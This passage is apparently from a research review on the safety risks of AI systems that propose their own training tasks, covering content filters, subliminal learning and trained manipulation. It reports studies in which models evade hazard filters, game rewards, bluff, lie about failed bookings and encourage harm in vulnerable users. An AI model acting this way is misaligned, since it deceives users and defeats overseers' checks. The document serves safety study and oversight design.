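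Zhao, Zhang and colleagues then read cases in which a note had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to do something, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. Together, they recorded the agent acting on requests, with no examples of it declining one. In a minority of cases, the note had only helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it could complete a harmful task it had previously attempted and failed. These made up between 0% and 17% of the cases on BrowserART, depending on the model, and between 18% and 39% in the household tests. The same distinction between willingness and competence applies to Absolute Zero's HEx-PHI scores, but nobody has counted how many of those replies reflect each.

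Shao and colleagues found a similar effect in a model that had been very safe to begin with. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of RedCode-Gen's malicious requests, but only 54.4% when its prompt included notes from 50 ordinary programming problems. In a different experiment, a customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then got suddenly worse after it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. Memory can evidently make a model less safe all at once, unlike the gradual decline that the same researchers saw in self-training.

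Absolute Zero's solver keeps no notes, so these experiments are an analogy rather than a direct test. The analogy is close in one respect, because the solver trains on thousands of tasks where the right response is always to answer, and it is never rewarded for declining.

One possible remedy is to add examples of refusal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tried this with agents given both harmless and harmful tasks. Notes about refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. A developer who mixes refusals into a self-training loop would need to test for refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe behaviour.

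### Would ordinary reasoning training do the same?

None of these studies shows that the harm comes from a model writing its own tasks. A solver that trains on human-written mathematics also gets thousands of problems that it should always answer. To isolate the effect of self-proposed tasks, someone would have to train two copies of a model with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, one on self-proposed tasks and the other on human-written ones, and then give both the same harmful requests. None of the studies did this. Shao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment comes close, but it used self-proposed tasks in both arms.

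The closest evidence on human-written tasks is encouraging. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics or code. They used about 1,400 harmful prompts on hate speech, physical danger and other subjects, and report that safety stayed the same or improved. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, as Absolute Zero's did. The comparison models had learned reasoning by supervised fine-tuning, which usually weakens safety. Shao and colleagues also found supervised fine-tuning worse than reinforcement learning, but in their experiment reinforcement learning did harm too.

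Cho and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for their result. Suppose that a model can reply to a prompt in several ways, and that *g*(*r*) is the chance that reply pattern *r* earns the reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β (the penalty for moving away from the original model) ideally multiplies the probability of each pattern by

- *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*)/β),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If *s*(*r*) is the chance that the pattern is safe, the average safety of the replies changes by at most

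- |Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*],

where the covariance and the average refer to the original model's replies. In words, training makes replies less safe only if the unsafe ones tend to earn more reward. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. With a harmful prompt, no reply earns a mathematics reward, so the formula predicts no change.

The argument treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes the model better at algebra can also change how it answers a question about poisons. Training applies the KL penalty only to prompts in the training set, so nothing directly prevents the model's other answers from changing. The argument therefore doesn't settle the question in dispute, which is whether training on harmless tasks affects answers to harmful requests.

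The theory is also of little use for the self-proposing systems. Absolute Zero has no KL penalty, so β is zero and the formula is undefined. SCOPE's penalty has a weight of 0.001, which hardly restrains training because a pattern that always succeeds can gain on one that always fails by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. Cho and colleagues give a second bound for cases in which safety and success are related. If a share *q* of the original replies succeeded and training moves all the probability to them, that bound is √(1/*q* − 1). For any task the model originally solved half the time or less, the bound is at least 1, which rules nothing out because the share of safe replies can't change by more than 1.

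*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the opposite result. After harmless reasoning training, models bypassed their own safety training without any user trying to trick them. They played down how harmful a request was in their written reasoning, then complied. The paper attributes this to a general increase in compliance and to the models' ability to make a request seem less harmful as they reason about it. A small amount of training on reasoning about safety largely corrected the problem without reducing the models' reasoning ability.

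The two findings can both be true. "Reasoning training" covers both imitation of worked solutions and reinforcement learning, and Cho and colleagues found imitation worse, as did Shao and colleagues. Training length may also matter, since Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early.

Cho and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both tested models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cho and colleagues' collection includes two, trained by reinforcement learning on code and on mathematics respectively. Shi and colleagues applied Absolute Zero's method, and the model's average attack success rate changed little, from 20.9% to 19.7%. This is slight evidence that self-proposed tasks are no worse than human-written ones, but the safety tests differed, and the sharp rise on SALAD-Bench suggests otherwise. For now, the decline in safety looks more like a general risk of narrow training on tasks that a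 model should always answer than a risk specific to self-proposed tasks. Self-proposal may add to the risk because the problems never run out, so a developer can continue a run for as long as they like.

### Testing the model as well as the tasks

Reading the tasks before training can't guarantee that a model will stay safe. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a finished file of problems and solutions, which a person could have read in full beforehand. They saw nothing harmful in the file, but the model lost 18 points on HarmBench after training on it. The file would also have passed a dry run like the one in ALAS. In other experiments, models have picked up hidden traits from data that looked clean. Reviewers still need to read the tasks to find hazardous ones, but only testing the model can show how the harmless-looking ones have changed it.

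Shao and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a self-improving agent run a set of safety tests before any change the agent makes to itself goes live. They also recommend labelling the versions known to be safe and keeping a working way to go back to them.

Evaluators need to compare each checkpoint with the model from before self-training, not just with the previous checkpoint. If a run loses seven points on HarmBench at an even pace over 200 steps, and the model is tested every ten steps, it would give only one or two more unsafe replies out of 400 at each test than at the last, and no one would stop the run over a change that small.

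Regular testing can take little compute. Running HarmBench 20 times over 200 training steps produces 8,000 replies, while the proposer alone writes about 38,000 tasks in that time on Absolute Zero's published settings. The compute saved could go toward more kinds of test, including harmless requests that the model should accept and harmful requests in the subject it trains on. The smaller Coder model lost seven points on HarmBench, but it almost stopped refusing requests on the test of malicious code.

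## How well can hazardous tasks be screened out?

Safety tests on checkpoints can reveal how training has changed a model, but only after the model has learned from the tasks. To prevent it from learning something dangerous, a developer needs a content filter that screens tasks before training, and must first decide what the filter should look for.

A task is hazardous if learning to do it well would give the solver a skill that could cause serious harm, such as producing a nerve agent or writing a working exploit (code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it). Offensive wording is a poor guide, since a puzzle that involves sorting a list of insults by length teaches sorting. An exercise that gives the solver an outdated web server and rewards it for reading a protected file teaches it to break in, even if the text reads like homework. In a case like this, the scoring rule reveals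 more than the wording, so a filter should examine both.

The boundary between hazardous and harmless tasks is hard to draw, because people who defend computers also write exploits and vaccine researchers also study how viruses spread. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Ignorance* that attempts to define it usually leave grey areas that people can take advantage of. When they removed biology text from a model's training data, they avoided this problem by using an existing set of exam questions as the target. That is harder for developers when a model proposes its own tasks, because it may write tasks that no exam covers.

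### Four kinds of filter

The filter that needs the least computing power is a list of forbidden words or software packages, which takes so little that it can be applied to every task. Absolute Zero has a list of forbidden Python modules, though it protects the computer and doesn't screen tasks by subject. *KnowRL* (2025), which trains a model to recognise what it can and can't do, discards proposed tasks that contain words such as "image" or "video". However, replacing a forbidden word with a synonym is enough to get a task past this kind of filter.

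A trained classifier requires more resources. It is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be hazardous. It takes the whole passage into account, so it can distinguish a history of smallpox from a laboratory method, but it may do badly on texts unlike its examples.

O'Brien and colleagues combined a key-term filter with a classifier. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology documents, and about 92% of their pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. ModernBERT, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, could then review the rest. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model itself.

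The third kind of filter is a large language model that reads each task alongside a written policy. It can consider a task's purpose, and a developer can change the policy without training a new classifier. SCOPE already has a judge that checks every task for relevance, and that judge could presumably apply a content policy too. Yu and colleagues provide some support for spelling the policy out. In their tests with misleading formatting, judges chose the better answer 28% to 52% of the time without written criteria, and 50% to 82% with them. But these tests compared answers, so they don't measure how often a judge would miss a hazardous task.

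Human review costs the most per task, but a person can notice a problem that nobody thought to put in the policy. Spot checks during the KnowRL runs showed that models had started to write overly simple or overly complex tasks, because certain phrases made it easier to earn the reward. The researchers added their keyword filter in response.

Random sampling is a good way to find problems that affect many tasks, but it can easily miss rare hazards. If one task in a thousand is hazardous, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random tasks at a minute each will spend about 17 hours and still have about a 37% chance of seeing no hazardous ones.

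### What gets through over a whole run

Absolute Zero's published settings produce 192 proposals per step, or 38,400 over 200 steps. Suppose that 0.1% of these are hazardous, and that a filter catches 90% of the hazardous tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative and were not measured in a self-proposing system.

There would then be about 38 hazardous tasks, and the filter would catch about 35 and let through about 4. It would also flag about 380 harmless tasks, so only about one in twelve flagged tasks would be hazardous. The table shows how much this depends on how common hazardous tasks are.

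| Share of tasks that are hazardous | Hazardous tasks in the run | Hazardous tasks that pass | Harmless tasks flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 384 | 38 | 380 | about 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 4 | 384 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 4 | fewer than 1 | 384 | about 1 in 112 |

At the middle rate, a person could review all the flags in about seven hours, compared with 640 hours for every task. But reviewers who see eleven false alarms for each hazardous task may stop reading carefully. A developer could first give the flagged tasks to a judge model and block only those it also considers hazardous. If the judge had the same error rates as the filter, the two together would block about 31 hazardous tasks and 4 harmless ones, but about 7 hazardous tasks would pass instead of 4. The estimate assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, but the same misleading wording might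 well fool both.

False alarms do less damage here than in a chatbot, where a wrongly blocked request leaves a user without an answer. The proposer can write another task, so a developer could block everything the filter flags and lose about 1% of the run's output. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little. False alarms do more damage if they fall mostly on one subject, since a filter that flags every mention of a virus would leave the model with hardly any biology tasks.

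Even four hazardous tasks among 38,400 can matter, because any that enter the pool early can be reused repeatedly as examples for the proposer. Whenever developers improve the filter, they should therefore rerun it on the whole pool as well as on new proposals.

### A proposer can learn what the filter misses

A proposer learns from the tasks that pass the filter and earn a good reward, so it can come to favour tasks that the filter misses, even without planning to evade it. Documents on the web, by contrast, don't change in response to a developer's filter.

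An average catch rate of 90% can hide large differences between wordings. Suppose the filter catches 99% of hazardous tasks that use plain wording but only 10% of those that describe the same thing in unusual terms. If nine in ten hazardous tasks use plain wording, the average is about 90%. If training moved all the hazardous tasks to the unusual wording, the filter would catch only 10%, and about 35 of the 38 in the example would pass.

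How strongly training favours such wording depends on what happens to a blocked task. A developer can drop it before the update, in which case the proposer learns nothing from the rejection. Absolute Zero instead gives a reward of −1 to a proposal that fails the gate. Suppose a hazardous task would earn 0.65 if it got through. With the penalty, its average reward would be about −0.98 if worded plainly and 0.49 if worded unusually.

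This large gap pushes the proposer away from plainly hazardous tasks, as intended, but the proposer can move to either harmless tasks or disguised hazardous ones. The outcome probably depends on how often it already disguises hazardous tasks, because training can only reinforce what the model produces. Dropping blocked tasks without a penalty removes part of this pressure, but a disguised task that passes still earns its reward. Giving blocked tasks a reward of zero would not be neutral in Absolute Zero, because the update compares each reward with an average.

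There is some evidence that models in these loops find gaps in the checks. KnowRL's models learned which phrases earned the reward. *SeRL* (2025), which also trains a model on instructions it generates, filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard. When the researchers removed that filter, the average reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept rising while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell sharply after about 100 steps. Neither experiment involved a filter for hazardous content, so they make it plausible that a proposer would get around one but don't show how quickly.

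A developer could check how well a hazard filter works by keeping a second one outside the training process. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that handles several measures of its generated problems this way, recording them only for analysis and never using them to reward the model, filter tasks or choose a checkpoint. If the second filter flagged a growing share of the tasks that the first one accepted, the first would probably be missing more hazardous tasks.

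Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, that a critic inside a training loop becomes a target for the model that trains against it. They recommend separating the part of the system that proposes changes from the part that accepts them. The critic may improve over time, but only by adding tests, and people should be able to audit its changes. This advice does not come from an experiment.

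### When refusals make a task pay

Absolute Zero's learnability reward treats a solver's refusal to attempt a task the same as a wrong answer. The formula suggests this could be a problem for hazardous tasks, though no one has observed it in a run.

If the solver can always do a task when it tries, the proposer earns nothing when the solver never refuses or always refuses. But if the solver refuses only some of the time, the easy task looks hard.

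| Share of attempts the solver refuses | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0 |

When the solver refuses a task 75% of the time, the proposer gets nearly the highest average reward the formula allows. The solver's reward trains it to comply, because a refusal counts as a failure. Once it complies reliably, the task stops earning the proposer a reward, and the proposer does better with tasks that the solver still refuses some of the time. This loop could remove the solver's inconsistent refusals one after another while leaving its consistent ones in place.

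A hazardous task enters training only if the proposer writes it, the gate accepts it, and the verifier can mark the answer. Python puzzles rarely involve anything a model would refuse to write. The risk is more realistic in a system that trains agents to attack simulated computer networks, where a program can easily check whether the attack worked.

The same attempts could also provide a warning with little extra computation. If the software counted refusals separately from wrong answers, a developer could send every task with at least one refusal to a reviewer. A task that the solver refuses a quarter of the time would be refused at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. The warning would become less reliable if the solver lost its tendency to refuse, as one of the Absolute Zero models did with malicious code. A frozen copy of the original model would be a more stable source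 of refusals.

### What audits of synthetic data cover

Most checks on machine-written training data concern its quality. Yang and colleagues explain that generated tasks must be solvable, varied and at the right level for the model. One method they describe, CoT-Self-Instruct, keeps a task with a checkable answer if the model's answers to it agree, and selects tasks without checkable answers using a model of human preferences. A task on making a toxin could pass all of these checks.

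Deduplication is also common. KnowRL discards a new task if its wording overlaps too much with an existing one. It also drops tasks whose text the starting model assigns very low probability, to remove badly formed ones. This probability check might also catch a hazardous task disguised in code words or strange spelling, although that isn't its purpose.

The records of origin that Yu and colleagues propose could be more useful for self-proposed tasks than for ordinary data. Each record could include the checkpoint that wrote the task and the earlier tasks given as examples in its prompt. If a reviewer found a hazardous task, the developer could then search for every later task whose prompt had included it and remove those too.

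O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned efforts to filter harmful material from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what or how much it removed, or how it measured success. Outsiders therefore can't replace the assumed error rates in the example above with real ones.

### Removing the knowledge before the loop begins

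A proposer can't easily write a task about something it knows nothing about, so one option is to filter the starting model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model saw all the text. For another, the researchers removed every document that their word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A third had the same main stage, but its final stage kept some flagged documents that a classifier had cleared.

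Researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no apparent loss on tests of other knowledge.

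The filtered models also resisted relearning the kind of text that had been removed, even when the researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. If a system that proposes its own training tasks started from a filtered model, a handful of hazardous biology tasks that got past the screening would probably teach it little.

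They also tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked about as well as data filtering at first, but quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A run in which a model proposes its own tasks is also a long course of further training on mostly harmless material, so keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start may protect more durably than suppressing it later.

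Data filtering gives much less protection when the model can look things up. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer. SCOPE's proposer writes tasks from documents and its solver searches for information, so a system of that kind could reintroduce the knowledge that filtering removed. The filter would then have to cover the documents and search results as well as the tasks.

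O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering can prevent harmful tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with dangerous requests. After two other groups removed toxic or harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency needs no precise knowledge.

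Their study did not cover exploits, which fit this account less well than biology does. A model can build an exploit from ordinary programming skill and trial and error on a running program. Removing exploits from the pretraining data might therefore only slow the model down. A self-proposing loop with a working verifier provides the practice it would need.

### Can a clean task carry a hidden trait?

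All these filters look for something visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student often becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, though it never saw the instruction.

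*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) supports the original claim about subliminal learning, but its results vary by trait, task and model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new kinds of training task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording the data does not reliably remove it.

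A filter that reads one task at a time is unlikely to detect a signal spread across many tasks. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher model's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, these random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference to the student. No single list was suspicious, because the signal lay in the frequencies across thousands of them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the training data.

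The original experiments found the effect only when teacher and student had the same starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between models with different starting weights, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student shared the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group did, and the median increase was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

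Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Nief and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions in the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its replies when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. Contrary to the LoRA finding, Tang and colleagues found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model after training all its weights.

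In Absolute Zero, the condition of a shared starting model holds as fully as it could, since the proposer and the solver are the same model. But this also means that the proposer usually has no trait that the solver lacks. Suppose that *p*(*x*) is the model's probability of writing a text *x*. Training the model to imitate *x* moves its weights in the direction ∇log *p*(*x*), and the average over everything it might write is

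- Σ *p*(*x*) ∇log *p*(*x*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*x*) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A model that imitated an unselected sample of its own writing would therefore not move in any particular direction on average. In a self-proposing loop, the direction comes from selection, that is, from which tasks pass the gate and which replies earn a reward. A new trait would have to arise there before the tasks could pass it on.

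This reassurance fails if the tasks or solutions come from a different version of the model. In Shao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, for example, a fresh copy of the starting model imitated solutions from a less safe, self-trained version. Subliminal learning might therefore explain part of the copy's loss of safety, but it doesn't easily explain all of it, because the copy ended up less safe than the model it was imitating. Training another copy on an unrelated model's solutions to the same tasks would help separate the two explanations.

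A similar situation could arise if a model picks up a bad trait and the developer restores an earlier, safe checkpoint but keeps the task pool. The restored model would then train on tasks from its less safe successor. The solver doesn't imitate the text of these tasks, so the effect might be small. Still, restoring the pool from the same date as the checkpoint would take little effort and would avoid the risk.

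A judge can also introduce a trait from outside the loop. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words and rewarded them with scores from a judge. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had a preference for a particular animal, in some cases only because its instructions said that it loved elephants. Although the student never saw any text from the judge, Kim and Choi detected a shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable experiments. The shifts were small and typically did not change which animal the student named. They also report that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers could influence the student's answers.

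SCOPE's judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so it is related closely enough to the model being trained to pass on a trait in this way. It should have only the starting model's traits unless its instructions add others, so those instructions deserve as careful a review as the proposer's. A judge from another model family may also help, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer from such judges. That protection may not extend to every training method. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word, which give the student far more information than a single score.

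## How would anyone notice that a model is training itself to manipulate?

A content filter can look for a toxin or an exploit, but a task that trains manipulation may contain nothing suspicious. Suppose a proposer writes a task that asks the solver to sell a used phone with a weak battery. Rewarding the solver for an accurate description trains it to be honest, while rewarding it more for a higher price may teach it not to mention the weak battery. The task could be worded identically in both cases, so an overseer who reads only the wording would miss the difference.

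Manipulation means getting someone to believe or do something by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, usually at their expense. Manipulation-relevant skills are those that make this possible, such as working out what someone knows and wants, bluffing, withholding information, and identifying the people who are easiest to sway. Honest negotiators and teachers use many of the same skills, so an overseer has to find out both whether training improves them and whether it makes the model more likely to use them dishonestly.

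### Whose decision earns the reward?

The scope for manipulation depends largely on who or what decides the reward, because a model can sway a buyer, a user or a judge model but not a Python interpreter.

| What decides the reward | Example | How influence could pay |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the answer | Predicting a function's output | Hardly at all |
| A program scores a deal that another party must accept | Bargaining over a price | Hiding a defect, inventing a rival offer |
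| An opponent's choices decide who wins | Poker, hidden-role games | Bluffing, casting suspicion on others |
| A user rates the reply or chooses between replies | Customer service, advertising | Flattery, false reports of success |
| A judge model gives marks | Essays and long answers | Confident tone, extra length |

Bargaining is easy to misclassify because a program can calculate the profit from an agreed price, which makes the reward look as objective as a mark in arithmetic. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a negotiator trained with this kind of reward. But the price depends on what the other side believes, and the program doesn't check how the negotiator got that price.

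The proposer needs a label too, because in Absolute Zero it gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, while the solver has little to gain from influence. A misleading comment in a program could turn an easy task into one that the solver gets right only twice in eight attempts, which would give the proposer a reward of 0.75. Removing every comment hurt performance, so a developer could instead have a frozen solver attempt each task with and without its comments, then read the tasks that become easier without them.

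### Games, bargaining and open-ended tasks

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) describes a model that learns by playing language games against itself. One set of weights plays both sides, so the model's opponent improves as it does. The tasks are only partly self-proposed, because the researchers choose the games. The winner receives 1, the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw. The training games were noughts and crosses, a trading game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn Poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king.

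Good play in Kuhn Poker requires deception. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Suppose the first player declines to bet, and the second then always bets one chip with the king and bets with the jack with probability *b*. A first player who holds the queen can pay one chip to call. If the other card is the jack, the call wins the three chips already on the table, and if it is the king, the call loses one chip. The two cards are equally likely, so calling breaks even when

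- 3*b* = 1, or *b* = 1/3.

The second player should therefore bluff with the jack one time in three. With fewer bluffs, a bet would usually reveal the king, and with more, the first player would profit by calling. A model that learns this has done nothing wrong, since both players know the game allows bluffing. The concern is that the habit may carry over to conversations where the other person expects the truth.

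Liu and colleagues looked for transfer of useful habits and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the poker transcripts and 71% of the mathematics solutions late in training. They didn't make a similar count for bluffing or report any measure of honesty.

The researchers tested the models on Truth and Deception, a game in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, the win rate rose from 49.6% before training to 84.0% after training on all three games. Most of the gain probably came from general competence at following rules and playing games, since a model trained only on noughts and crosses, which involves no hidden information or conversation, reached 79.9%. The published rates also combine the two roles, so it's unclear from them whether the model got better at lying or at detecting lies.

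*Used Car Salesbots* (2026) offers more direct evidence, from bargaining. It reports that training a buyer or a seller for its own gain made that side bargain better and behave less honestly. This happened even though the training did not reward deception itself and kept the model close to its original behaviour. When one model trained on both sides at once, it settled into one-sided deals that left buyer and seller with less in total than before training. An ordinary judge model could detect the deception, which is encouraging for oversight.

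Some models deceive in negotiations without such training. *LLM Rationalis* (2025) found that models, especially OpenAI's o4-mini, made up fallback offers to strengthen their position. An overseer therefore has to compare a trained negotiator with its starting model before concluding that the training caused its lies.

In more complicated games, a model may not learn much from wins and losses alone. Yu and Li (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games in which players hide their roles and try to steer a vote. Rewarding only the final result did not reliably improve play, because one result is little evidence of which of many remarks helped. Adding rewards for reading other players and influencing them did improve play, and people rated the resulting behaviour as more persuasive. A reward for influence is at least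 easy to spot, because a developer has to write it into the scoring rule.

The solver in SCOPE has no opponent to outwit, but Kwan and colleagues train it to score well with a judge model. A topic filter wouldn't detect it if the solver learned to impress the judge.

A learnability reward could make matters worse if a self-proposing system trained persuasion. Yu and colleagues point out that open-ended tasks usually lack a success rate for judging difficulty. A simulated listener who says yes or no would supply one, so developers have a reason to use it. Under Absolute Zero's formula, the proposer would earn nothing for a true claim that every listener accepts, but 0.75 for a doubtful claim that wins over two listeners in eight. As the solver improved, the proposer would need more stubborn listeners or weaker cases to keep its reward high. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody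 has reported such a run.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

The clearest early demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice on risky decisions, and politics.

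Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted approval for them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users likely to reward harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or overdependent. The model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible.

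The study's use of simulated users is a weakness, and Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice on risky decisions unrealistic. They argue, however, that a small minority of real users behaving this way would be enough. The models are now old, but larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both versions.

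The models had instructions to stay truthful. The table shows the percentage of messages that a judge model flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
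| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most started low and rose only a little. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Its summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Populist rhetoric is a debatable sign of manipulation, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views.

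The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by facts such as age and income instead of by life stories. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average across the models and training methods. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Competition can evidently produce deception that nobody requested, but it does not do so in every setting.

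### People may reward false claims too

The simulated audiences could not look anything up. El and Zou suggest that real people might draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which would weaken the effect, but more recent evidence makes that hard to rely on.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The models moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

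The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

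A developer who used human listeners as the source of reward therefore couldn't rely on them to punish lies. SCOPE's judge also tended to favour long answers, which could teach a model to pack in more claims and so make it more persuasive, even if it never received a persuasion task. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

These findings suggest that a model might already be very persuasive when it starts training itself. But they don't show lasting control over people's opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

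No published study appears to measure manipulation in a curriculum that a model proposed for itself. The bargaining experiments measure honesty in self-play, and the audience experiments measure deception under competition, but the model doesn't choose its own tasks in either.

### Checks, and what they would miss

Developers could start by labelling every task with the person, program or model whose belief or choice decides the reward. This takes little effort because the scoring rule exists before training, and it doesn't depend on finding suspicious wording. If a proposer can write its own scoring criteria, each task needs its own label. Developers can use the labels to find tasks where manipulation could increase the reward, but not to tell whether the model is manipulating anyone.

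Reading the transcripts that earned the highest rewards would help people notice manipulation, provided they can see information that the listener couldn't. A false booking confirmation looks like good service to a reader who can't see the error message. One of El and Zou's trained models reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article said at least 78, and a reader would need the article to notice the discrepancy.

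Manipulation that targets only a few users is hard to find by looking for high rewards, because honest conversations with satisfied users earn them too. A random sample of conversations can easily miss it. A better test is to give the model pairs of conversations that differ only in the description of the user, as Williams and colleagues did, and compare the replies. This would still miss manipulation triggered by a cue the testers didn't think to vary.

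The model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. In the therapy experiment, the reasoning nearly always described harmful advice as good for the user. In SPIRAL's games, the reasoning almost disappeared when the researchers trained on raw rewards without first subtracting the average for each game and role. An overseer should treat a sudden drop in the length of the reasoning as a warning.

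Repeating the same tests of deception and persuasion at each checkpoint can show gradual change, but general tests may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but didn't remove the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Tests need to resemble the training tasks and include facts that the model knows but the user doesn't, so that evaluators can identify lies.

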